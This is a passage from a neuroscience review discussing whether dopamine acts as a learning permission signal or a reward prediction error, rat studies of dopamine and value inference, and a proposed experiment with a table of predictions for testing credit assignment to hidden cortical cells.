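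In a three-factor rule, the third factor controls when synapses change, while what is learned depends on which cells are active at the time. A dopamine burst that arrives while a rat is hearing two sounds could link them, even if the burst carries no information about which sounds they are. This is more consistent with dopamine as a general signal that permits learning than with dopamine as an error in predicted reward.

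The dopamine signal also seems to reflect knowledge that simple TD learning would not provide. Krausz, Comrie and colleagues, in *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment*, recorded dopamine in the accumbens as rats foraged in a changing maze. Dopamine ramped up as a rat ran toward a reward port, in proportion to the value of each place along the way. After a reward, values spread back along the path the rat had taken, as in TD learning. Values also changed in places the rat had not just visited, which suggests that the rat inferred them from an internal map.

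Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found a simpler case of such inference. After rats had eaten their fill of a food, their dopamine response to a cue for it fell immediately, before the cue and food were paired again. A learner with only stored values would have had to experience the cue again before lowering its value.

The work of Krausz and colleagues on "dual credit assignment" shows that the brain has at least two ways of working out which locations deserve credit for a reward. Both could contribute to the same dopamine signal, but neither determines which neurons should change.

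### What a test of deeper credit would need

None of these experiments tests whether dopamine assigns credit to cells more than one synapse away from the output. They measured spines on striatal cells, the activity of those cells, dopamine or the animal's behavior. A hidden unit in this sense would be a more distant cell, such as a cortical neuron that influences the prediction only through the striatum. According to *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems*, a theoretical paper from 2022, learning would be very inefficient if every synapse got the same credit for a reward. These experiments don't test whether the brain avoids this problem through dopamine, through some other signal or not at all.

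To find out, an experimenter would first have to know each cell's effect on the output, the outgoing weight uⱼ in the theory. One way is to activate cortical cells one at a time and measure how value-related activity in the striatum changes. A more precise way is to use a computer as the output. It could read the activity of a few dozen chosen cells, sum it with positive weights for some cells and negative weights for others, and trigger dopamine when the total is higher than expected. The experimenter would then know every uⱼ exactly.

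The next step is to follow the inputs to those cells over days of learning and compare cells that were equally active and received equal dopamine. The main possibilities predict different changes after a positive error.

| How the hidden cells learn | Cells that raise the output | Cells that lower the output |
|---|---|---|
| They don't, and only later synapses change | No change | No change |
| Plain shared error | Inputs strengthen | Inputs strengthen |
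| Individual credit | Inputs strengthen | Inputs weaken |
| Fixed random feedback | Unrelated to their effect | Unrelated to their effect |

The last row assumes that the computer keeps the weights fixed. Feedback alignment needs weights that adapt, so a second stage with adjustable weights would be needed to test whether learning then improves.

Opposite changes in the two groups would not by themselves show that dopamine is responsible, because the cells might get their individual signals elsewhere, such as from feedback onto their dendrites. The experimenter would also have to flip the sign of some cells' weights in the computer partway through and see whether their learning reversed. They would then have to replace the natural dopamine with an even release of the same average size, while keeping the cells' activity unchanged. If the cells continued to receive individual credit, dopamine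 could still determine when they learn, but some other signal must determine the direction each one changes.
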